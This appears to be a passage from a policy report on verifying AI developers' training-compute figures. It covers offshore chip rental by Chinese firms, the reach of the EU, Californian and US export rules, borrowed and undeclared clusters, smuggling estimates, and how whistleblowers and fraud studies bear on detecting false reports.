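Developers often train models in other countries or on chips that a partner owns, and this is usually lawful. The compute counts towards a threshold wherever the chips are. But the bills, access logs and electricity readings belong to the host, and the verifier may have no power to make the host hand them over. A developer that leaves borrowed chip-hours out of its total can still show the verifier genuine records of everything it did on its own machines.

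Most of the public evidence about training abroad concerns Chinese companies that rented NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. This evidence shows how such deals work and which records exposed them, but it includes no allegation that the companies gave a regulator a false compute figure.

### Chinese developers and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But BIS held that an exporter needed a licence if a Chinese company would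 use more than half of a data centre's compute. That may explain why NVIDIA reportedly told data centres to give Chinese companies no more than 49% of their capacity, a limit mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

In *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs summarises a Financial Times report that the two companies were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Unnamed sources with direct knowledge of the work told the newspaper that the shift began in April 2025, when the US tightened controls on a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators, which owned and ran the chips.

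The Wall Street Journal later reported a more specific plan, which The Decoder describes in *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, on a cluster of about 36,000 NVIDIA B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani had already leased older chips to ByteDance there since February 2025. Aolani said it followed all export rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them. An NVIDIA spokesman said the rules allowed such clouds "by design". These statements confirm the kind of deal, but the cluster's size comes from the newspaper's sources.

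At 40% utilisation, 36,000 chips with the example run's peak rate would pass the European threshold in eight days, and B200s are faster. But ByteDance reportedly wanted the cluster for serving customers as well as for research, so we can't tell from the number of chips how much training it would do there.

There is less evidence about other developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was reportedly in talks with at least one European data centre to lease 8,000 or more chips for inference, and had also asked about training. The Financial Times' sources said DeepSeek trained inside China on chips it had bought before the latest restrictions, but The Information later reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on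 NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 (Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips lawfully abroad or used smuggled ones in China.

### Alibaba and Megaspeed

The best-documented case involves Alibaba and Megaspeed International, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, according to a Bloomberg analysis of trade records published in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Bloomberg has also reported that Megaspeed rented much of this computing power to Alibaba. At least five companies appear to have taken part in the arrangement, and each probably holds different records.

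| Company | Country | Reported role | Records it would probably hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Customer and AI developer | Job logs, saved copies of models |
| Apex | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that paid in advance | Service agreement, payments |
| Megaspeed | Singapore | Cloud provider | Chip purchases, invoices |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary that ran the chips | Chip inventory, access logs |
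| YTL | Malaysia | Data centre in Johor | Electricity readings |

Documents support some of these links. Filings with Singapore's company registry show that Apex and Megaspeed signed a service agreement in January 2024. In June, Apex prepaid up to nearly $474 million, and Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as collateral. Customs records show 60 NVIDIA servers arriving in Indonesia and 30 in Malaysia that month.

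The filings don't state the purpose of the agreement, but an unnamed person close to Alibaba said Megaspeed was to rent AI computing power to the company. Another unnamed source put the prepayment much higher, at about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at the YTL site, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

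On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on its trade blacklist. It cited a risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users, but the findings behind its decision are unclear. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. The suspected smuggling is separate from the rental of chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. The published records don't show how many operations Alibaba performed or which models it trained.

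Cases like these can't show how much offshore training goes unnoticed. Megaspeed attracted attention after buying billions of dollars of chips, and US officials suspected smuggling. The example run would need only $14.4 million of rented chip-hours, which would be unlikely to attract press attention. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The estimate doesn't cover how much of the training done on that capacity is reported.

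### Which laws reach training abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. If the developer of the example run used a data centre in Johor, it would have to count the same operations and notify the Commission at the same threshold.

Article 54 of the act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the AI Office. But the open-source exemption from the documentation duty also covers this requirement, so a foreign developer that releases an open model and estimates its training compute at just under 10^25 FLOP may have neither technical documentation nor a representative in the EU.

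The AI Office can ask the provider for more information and evaluate the model. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale or fine a provider that gives misleading answers. These powers apply to the provider, so a Malaysian data centre that sells no models in Europe doesn't have to answer the AI Office's questions, and European officials couldn't inspect it without Malaysia's consent. The AI Office would have to ask the provider to obtain the host's invoices and access logs. Providers could secure a right to those records in their hosting contracts in advance.

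California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much compute it used, so training abroad doesn't take a company outside the definition. Whether the state can enforce the law in practice depends on the company's ties to California. A California court can generally order a company within its jurisdiction to produce documents the company controls, even if they are stored abroad. To get documents from an independent operator of a foreign data centre, it would usually need help from a foreign court. The state would also need a reason to investigate, since developers don't file a compute figure under SB 53.

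Other countries' laws can block a request too. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. That could prevent even a willing host from handing over a developer's job logs.

The host country may know little about who uses its data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose this and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. Colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other companies' machines, may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

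Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of controlled chips they import. It would need to collect these figures for each site, because a single training run would be hard to detect in a national total. The example run's 14 MW would be 0.06% of the combined maximum demand of Malaysia's data centres, which is about 23,500 MW according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026).

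Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models, as Heim and colleagues describe. The plan ended when President Trump revoked the order, and CNAS reports that no binding requirement has replaced it.

### The American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, an interim BIS rule began restricting the rental of computing power by companies from China and about 20 other countries. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives these companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already in place, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

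BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Each chip in the example run scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 when working with 16-bit numbers, so the limit equals 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives 750 for NVIDIA's H100 and H200. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take about 386 days to reach the European threshold. The example cluster is 13 times the limit.

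A company can't stay under the limit by dividing its work among data centres that share workloads, because BIS adds their capacity together. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also covers computing power supplied to a customer that trains models for a Chinese user, even if the customer is in an unrestricted country.

The rule should create new records. BIS expects exporters to keep evidence of each data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. For chips sent to American companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, suppliers must file monthly reports listing the product, quantity, destination and parent companies involved.

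These records would help a verifier establish who had access to how many chips. They wouldn't show training compute, because the remote-access limit applies to capacity rather than the number of operations a customer performs. The limit also doesn't cover American or European developers that train abroad.

The rule could also make some rentals harder to find. Before November, a host could describe its Chinese customers openly, as Aolani did. An unlicensed rental above the limit could now mean the host is breaking US law, so both the host and the customer have a reason to hide the rental.

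WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this, since BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have granted it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not acted on it in November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

### Capacity borrowed from partners

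A developer can also borrow computing power without an ordinary invoice. An investor might provide it in return for shares, or a parent company might share its cluster, as High-Flyer did with DeepSeek. A customer that wants a specialised model might run part of the training on its own chips. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape oversight by classifying its use of compute as internal, and the same reasoning applies to compute provided by a partner.

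Suppose a partner trains the example model on the first 6 trillion tokens and gives the developer a saved copy. The developer trains it on the remaining 9 trillion using its own 10,000 chips, which takes 18 days, and reports only that part. Its hardware-based figure of 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP is 15% higher than its parameter-based figure of 5.4 × 10^24, the same gap as for the full run. The developer's electricity readings, chip inventory and job logs all support its report.

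If a developer left out training done by a partner, its first saved copy of the model would reveal the omission. Training from scratch normally starts with random parameters, which predict text no better than chance. If the first copy already predicts text well, someone must have trained it before. Its step counter might also start at 400,000 if the partner had trained the model on 6 trillion tokens, at 15 million tokens per step.

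The developer might then say that it had built on another company's model. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, that wouldn't justify the low figure. The developer used one and a half times as much compute as the partner, so it would count as the provider of the modified model and have to add the partner's compute to its own.

Borrowed compute is harder to trace when the partner only generates synthetic data. The developer receives text files, then trains a model from random initial parameters as usual, so the saved copies of the model look normal. The verifier would need the partner's generation logs or the developer's records of where the data came from.

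### Finding the missing compute

The most direct evidence is in the host's accounts and logs, which should show the customer, the chip-hours and the dates. The host's storage logs may also record a download of the trained model, which is too small to stand out in monthly traffic totals.

Payments can lead a verifier to a host it didn't know about. In the Megaspeed case, Apex's prepayment appeared in public filings because Megaspeed had pledged shares in return. A developer that rented the same capacity month by month might leave no public record, but the payments should still appear in its own accounts. If the developer reported no offshore training, an auditor could ask what the payments were for.

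Customs records are useful for finding large clusters. If the 90 servers that arrived in Indonesia and Malaysia in June 2024 held eight chips each, as is common, they contained 720 chips, too few to pass the European threshold within a year. A verifier would therefore also need the records of Megaspeed's later purchases. Customs records also show only where a server entered a country, and the owner may move it afterwards. Singapore's prime minister said his government lacked full information on where chips ended up, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

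Manufacturers' sales records are sometimes easier to obtain, because the manufacturer may be in the verifier's own country. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA stopped selling to the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed that month.

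Even so, cooperation between the two governments was slow. The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore says it learned of the American interest only at the June inspection. Its police later found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, but said she had knowingly given them inaccurate information.

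Singapore also repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI to help secure cooperation from Super Micro, an American server maker. Singapore says it received only limited help, according to iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. Super Micro denies that its cooperation was limited and says Megaspeed was never its customer, according to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026).

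A regulator checking training compute could find it even harder to get help. Singapore was investigating possible breaches of its own laws, but underreporting compute to the AI Office probably wouldn't break any law in the country where the training took place. The authorities there might therefore have no legal power to seize the host's logs, even if they wanted to help. Regulators could address this by agreeing in advance on terms that let each of them collect records for the others.

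## Clusters that are never declared

When a developer trains on a borrowed cluster, the host has records of the training. A developer could also own a cluster that it has told nobody about. The verifier then has no figure to test and nobody to ask, so it has to find the building or the chips.

The smaller the undeclared cluster a verifier needs to find, the harder the task. About 800 of the example run's chips could reach the European threshold within a year, and they would draw about 1.1 MW. Reaching the American threshold in that time would take about 7,900 chips, drawing 11 MW. Only some methods could find the smaller cluster.

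| Method | Smallest site it could plausibly find | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10 MW, or 7,000 to 10,000 chips | Published estimate |
| Heat images | Unknown, probably similar | No published minimum |
| Construction permits | About 1 MW in principle | Backup generators often need a permit |
| Grid connections | About 1 MW in principle | Utilities know their large customers |
| Sales and purchase records | A few dozen chips | Cases found in public documents |
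| Chip registry | 16 chips | Proposed reporting limit |
| Other data centre suppliers | Unknown | No published minimum |
| Short-notice inspection | Any size | Requires a location to inspect |

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators identify everyone with access to large amounts of computing power, then check whether any of them has put a model on the European market without notifying the Commission. Cloud providers could identify large customers, and regulators could keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Some of this information is already public. For example, Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Chip vendors could also be required to disclose large sales. Erben and colleagues would use satellites and other intrusive monitoring mainly as a last resort, against companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

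They think such a search is easier because few companies have clusters large enough to cross the threshold. This argument is more convincing for clusters of 10,000 chips, which can cross it in a month, than for clusters of 800 chips, which take about a year.

### Satellite images and heat

Epoch AI maintains a public map of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation distinguishes these data centres from warehouses and factories.

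The search usually starts with a tip. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of one county, found newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A cluster that its developer kept out of the news would be much harder to find this way.

Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The researchers concentrate on large, recent data centres, mostly in the United States, many of which their owners announced, so 46% is not the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

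*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, cites an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW and might miss smaller ones. The example cluster, at 14 MW, is just above that limit, while a cluster of 800 chips is far below it.

Finding a building also doesn't show what is inside. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Some AI data centres lack the usual signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

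Heat can help show that a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests infrared imaging, because a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Ordinary images can also show activity. Epoch AI used coloured streaks left by moving fans as part of its evidence that one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating.

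Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 170 MW of computing equipment, with the performance of 81,000 H100s. The estimate, which relies on company disclosures as well as satellite images, shows that outsiders can measure a large site in China. But Horinger is about 12 times the size of the example cluster, and Huawei hasn't kept it secret.

### Permits and grid connections

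Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need a permit for them. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, owner and building plans. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

A cluster of 800 chips might need a generator permit, but so might a hospital or a factory, so the verifier would have to pick out the data centre from many other buildings. Some local governments also don't publish permits online. Permits are therefore more useful for checking a suspicious address than for finding one.

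Electricity use presents the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, compares the 700 W that an H100 uses with the consumption of an average American home. By that comparison, the example cluster uses as much electricity as 20,000 homes, and a cluster of 800 chips uses as much as 1,600 homes. A utility would know about either customer but might not know what the electricity was for.

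European regulators could narrow the search for undeclared clusters by comparing utilities' lists of large customers with the energy reports that data centres above 500 kW must already file. A customer that drew a steady 1.1 MW but filed no report might be worth inspecting. This comparison wouldn't find a cluster that generated its own power or shared a connection with a factory.

### Chip sales and registries

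A verifier can also start with the chips, since a few companies make nearly all of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses an international registry of AI chips. If owners had to report every purchase, transfer and disposal, a verifier could ask where any missing chips had gone without first finding the data center.

The draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, proposes a very low threshold for registering clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections between them, or work together over a network.

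In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, which is the amount on 16 H100s. Some clusters have little computing power relative to their memory, so a limit on computing power alone would miss them.

One cluster of 16 H100s would take about 50 years to reach the European threshold. The limit is meant to catch networks of small clusters. Enforcing it would require records of chip ownership, because each cluster would draw about 22 kW, too little to give it away.

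Purchase records have revealed quantities of chips far too small for satellites to find. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips in the published procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutions. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. These cases all left public records, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the true volume.

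Suppliers may notice a large order themselves. Epoch AI describes a case in which a $120 million order led NVIDIA to inspect the installation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled, so an inspection by the seller doesn't guarantee that chips aren't diverted. Data centres also need specialised equipment besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using records from suppliers of that equipment to find hidden sites.

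### Chips that are smuggled or unaccounted for

A registry would start with large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Governments or manufacturers may know who has the other 4.5 million. But a registry would have to account for about 99.95% of all the chips to leave fewer than 10,000 missing, and 99.996% to leave fewer than 800.

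Smuggling estimates show how far the records are from that standard.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate equals about a third of China's computing capacity, enough for 66 clusters the size of the example. The chips are probably spread among many buyers, but 1% of them, running together at 40% utilisation, could reach the European threshold in about 44 days.

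Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. The first started with indictments and news reports covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for doubtful allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the quantity each sold. Their central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI assumed was 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

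The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method. CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Two comparisons of records give more specific leads. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that reportedly rented chips to Alibaba, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China. Trade data show another gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A verifier could use these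 gaps to decide whose records to examine next, although they don't show where the equipment is.

### Training across scattered small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes from simulations that large training runs on scattered small sites are feasible at extra cost. Satellites and permits would be of little use against such runs. The paper also rates possible countermeasures, assuming governments implement them.

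| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are the author's judgement and don't come from the simulations. The paper recommends the first four measures. The author rates chip tracking highly because scattered training is less efficient, so it needs more chips and there are more purchases to find. Scattered training also needs more staff to install and maintain the equipment, any of whom could report it.

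Location checks would time a chip's replies to servers in known places. Because a signal can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. However, many chips already in use lack the necessary features, and owners can't always add them later.

Inspections get only a medium rating, although evidence from one site could expose the rest of a network. Inspectors also need other methods to choose the sites. The paper gives a rate of 18 inspections a year for American and Russian nuclear inspections. At that rate, it would take more than 18 years to visit all the data centres above 10 MW, even using the lower estimate of 335.

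Limits on internet speed would slow scattered training, which is why they rate highly against companies. But the paper rejects them because they would be almost impossible to enforce without restricting ordinary households. Monitoring traffic would be ineffective because most traffic is encrypted and its patterns are easy to disguise.

Ansari warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Registries would then matter more, because they don't depend on finding a large facility.

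### Hiding from a regulator and hiding from a treaty

A company that evades a domestic law usually has to buy its chips, electricity and equipment from other companies. Where the law allows, its government can demand those suppliers' records, question employees and search buildings. The company also normally wants to sell its model, and a strong model from a company with no known large cluster would prompt questions about where it was trained.

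A state evading a treaty has more ways to keep a cluster secret. It can build on a military site and supply its own electricity, and it may never release the model. It can also classify the records and imprison anyone who reveals them, which is why the rating for whistleblower programmes falls from high to low when the evader is a state. The other parties can inspect only what the treaty allows, and must otherwise rely on satellites and intelligence agencies.

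A state that depends on foreign suppliers has more difficulty hiding its chip purchases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That argument is weaker for a state that makes its own chips, because it also controls the factory's records. China is the main example, although Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026.

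### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is strong evidence that no hidden cluster exists only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has a hidden cluster. If the search had a 25% chance of finding it, finding nothing lowers the verifier's estimate only to 7.7%. If the search had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to 1.1%.

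The verifier rarely knows how likely it is to find an undeclared cluster, because the sites it has found reveal little about those it has missed. Using several detection methods helps less than it seems to when they share a weakness. For example, satellites could miss a cluster of 800 smuggled chips in an old factory because it is small, a search of building permits could miss it because the building already exists, and a check of sales records could miss it because the buyer used a false name.

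Verifiers could test how likely they are to find an undeclared cluster. One team could choose regions containing data centres of 1 to 10 MW whose locations it already knew, and another could search for them without that information. If the second team found three out of ten, its failure to find an undeclared cluster elsewhere would be weak evidence that none existed there.

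## Employees as a source of detection

A cluster of 800 chips may be too small for satellites to find, but somebody has to order the chips, install them and pay for the electricity. For every kind of false compute report, some employee, contractor or supplier has information that contradicts it, though it is much less certain how often such people speak up.

### Who would know what

| False report | People likely to know | What they would know |
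|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate presented as the size of the run | Engineers who calculated both | The higher result |
| Stage of the work left out | Researchers who ran that stage | That its output went into the model |
| False utilisation or token count | Cluster engineers, training researchers | The real speed and number of steps |
| One run split between companies | Lawyers, finance staff | Who owns the companies |
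| Training booked as inference | Cluster engineers, finance staff | The job's purpose, or the missing revenue |
| Borrowed chips left out | The host's operators, finance staff | The hours used and the invoices |
| Undeclared cluster | Technicians, electricians, chip suppliers | That the site exists |

Most of these people would need to know both the true figure and the reported one to recognise a false report, but they know only one of them. The cluster engineers on the example run know that training took 30 days, but they may never see what the legal team sends to the European Commission. The lawyer who writes "26 days" may have copied it from a summary. Those who prepared the false figure and the managers who approved it are the most likely to know both numbers, but they also have the most to lose by exposing the discrepancy.

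A regulator could easily require the engineers who ran the training job to sign off on the chip count, dates, utilisation and token count in the final filing. More people would then see both the true and the reported figures. An outside auditor could also interview those engineers instead of relying on documents that management selected.

### How corporate fraud comes to light

There is no public case of a developer giving a regulator a false compute figure, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined all reported frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, 6%.

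Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of cases. Afterwards they found slightly more than half. Stronger official checks may have helped, but outsiders and ordinary employees still found nearly half the cases.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Of these, 43% were detected through a tip and 15% through internal audit, the next most common source. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips led to the detection of roughly a quarter of all the cases. Vendors, which for an AI developer include data-centre hosts and chip sellers, gave 11% of the tips.

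These percentages may not carry over well to compute reports. About 90% of the ACFE cases involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. A company usually wants to hear about theft by its staff, but it may benefit from a low compute figure. Whistleblowers in the survey who went to a person instead of a formal hotline most often chose their direct supervisor (32%), who in a compute case might have ordered the false entry. The frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are a closer match, because more of them served the company or its managers.

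Tips can also come late. The typical fraud in the ACFE survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The example training run takes one month, so customers could be using the model long before a tip arrived. Frauds lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one, though some of that difference may arise because organisations with a channel are better managed in general.

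Large financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. US law lets a private person bring a qui tam suit against a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that these awards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. Without such awards, they concluded, employees seem to lose by reporting fraud (quoted in Business Ethics, *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?*, 2010). In a 2009 version of the paper, they also found that access to information significantly affects who becomes a whistleblower, which supports showing the reported figure to more engineers.

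The ACFE survey offers weaker support for rewards. Organisations that paid whistleblowers had a median loss only 7% lower than those that didn't, the smallest difference for any of 18 anti-fraud measures. But only 14% of organisations offered rewards, and the survey doesn't separate token payments from ones large enough to replace a career's earnings. Qui tam awards can be far larger than token payments because they are a share of sums that can reach millions of dollars.

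### The frauds that nobody finds

Both studies cover only detected frauds. They show where tips come from but not how likely a tip is, because neither sample includes employees who knew about an undetected fraud and kept quiet.

Suppose 100 frauds each involve 200 people and half are discovered, while another 100 each involve five people and only 5% are discovered. A researcher would see 55 cases, 50 of them large, and might conclude that fraud usually involves many people and that secrets are hard to keep, although half of all the frauds were small and 95 of those were never discovered.

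The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 allowed researchers to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators, investors and the media examined them more closely than other companies. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, this scrutiny exposed three times as much fraud at the former Andersen clients as at other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, then normal scrutiny found only a third of the fraud that closer scrutiny could find.

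In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) treat the remaining two-thirds as a lower bound on the share of fraud that goes undetected, since even the closer scrutiny may have missed some cases. The detected share ranges from 29% to 52%, depending on the kind of misconduct they count. They estimate that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

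If only a third of frauds come to light and employees reveal 19% of those, employees reveal about 6% of all frauds. The estimate is rough because the two studies define fraud differently, but it gives a regulator less reason to rely on whistleblowers than the 43% in the ACFE survey does.

### How one assumption changes the odds

If N people know about a false report, and each independently has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

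1 − (1 − p)^N

If fifty people know about the underreporting and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. The 1% is invented, and nobody has measured the true rate at AI developers.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three secrets that insiders exposed to estimate the chance that any one person who knows a secret will expose it in a given year. His lowest estimate, about four in a million, comes from PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. His highest, 60 times greater, comes from a scandal over unsound forensic tests at the FBI.

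| Yearly probability per person | 5 people know | 50 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1% (invented) | 4.9% | 39% | Almost 100% |

The PRISM rate depends heavily on how many people knew the secret. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, although he says far fewer probably knew. If only 300 had known, his method would give a rate 100 times higher, and the chance for a thousand people would rise from 0.4% to 34%. Grimes chose the larger number to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would fail even on assumptions that favoured the conspirators. His rate is therefore meant as a minimum, and a verifier shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

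All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out, so his sample has the same bias as the fraud studies. He acknowledges that this could make his estimates too high, but thinks his cautious headcounts more than compensate. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a critique of his paper, cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that there is no reason to believe conspiracies usually get exposed. A longer list of famous leaks wouldn't answer Coady's argument, because it would still leave out the secrets that people kept.

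The mathematics also drew criticism. In the *Reader Comments* on the journal's website (PLOS ONE, 2016), one reader called the model's input values "completely unsupportable". In *Correction* (2016), Grimes fixed equations that failed when the number of conspirators changed over time. He said his conclusions, which assumed a constant number, still held.

The model also uses the probability of a leak in one year as its yearly leak rate. That rate therefore can't exceed one, and the chance of exposure within a year never rises above 63%, however many people know. This cap barely affects results for small groups, so the choice of p matters far more for a compute report. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the same equation.

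Independence is a more doubtful assumption for a single company, where the staff share managers, lawyers and a culture. Suppose that at one developer in ten, each of the fifty people had a 10% chance of reporting, and at the other nine nobody would report. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of a report from a randomly chosen developer falls from 39% to about 10%, so a regulator that assumed independence would overestimate its chance of a tip.

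### Would the law protect the engineer?

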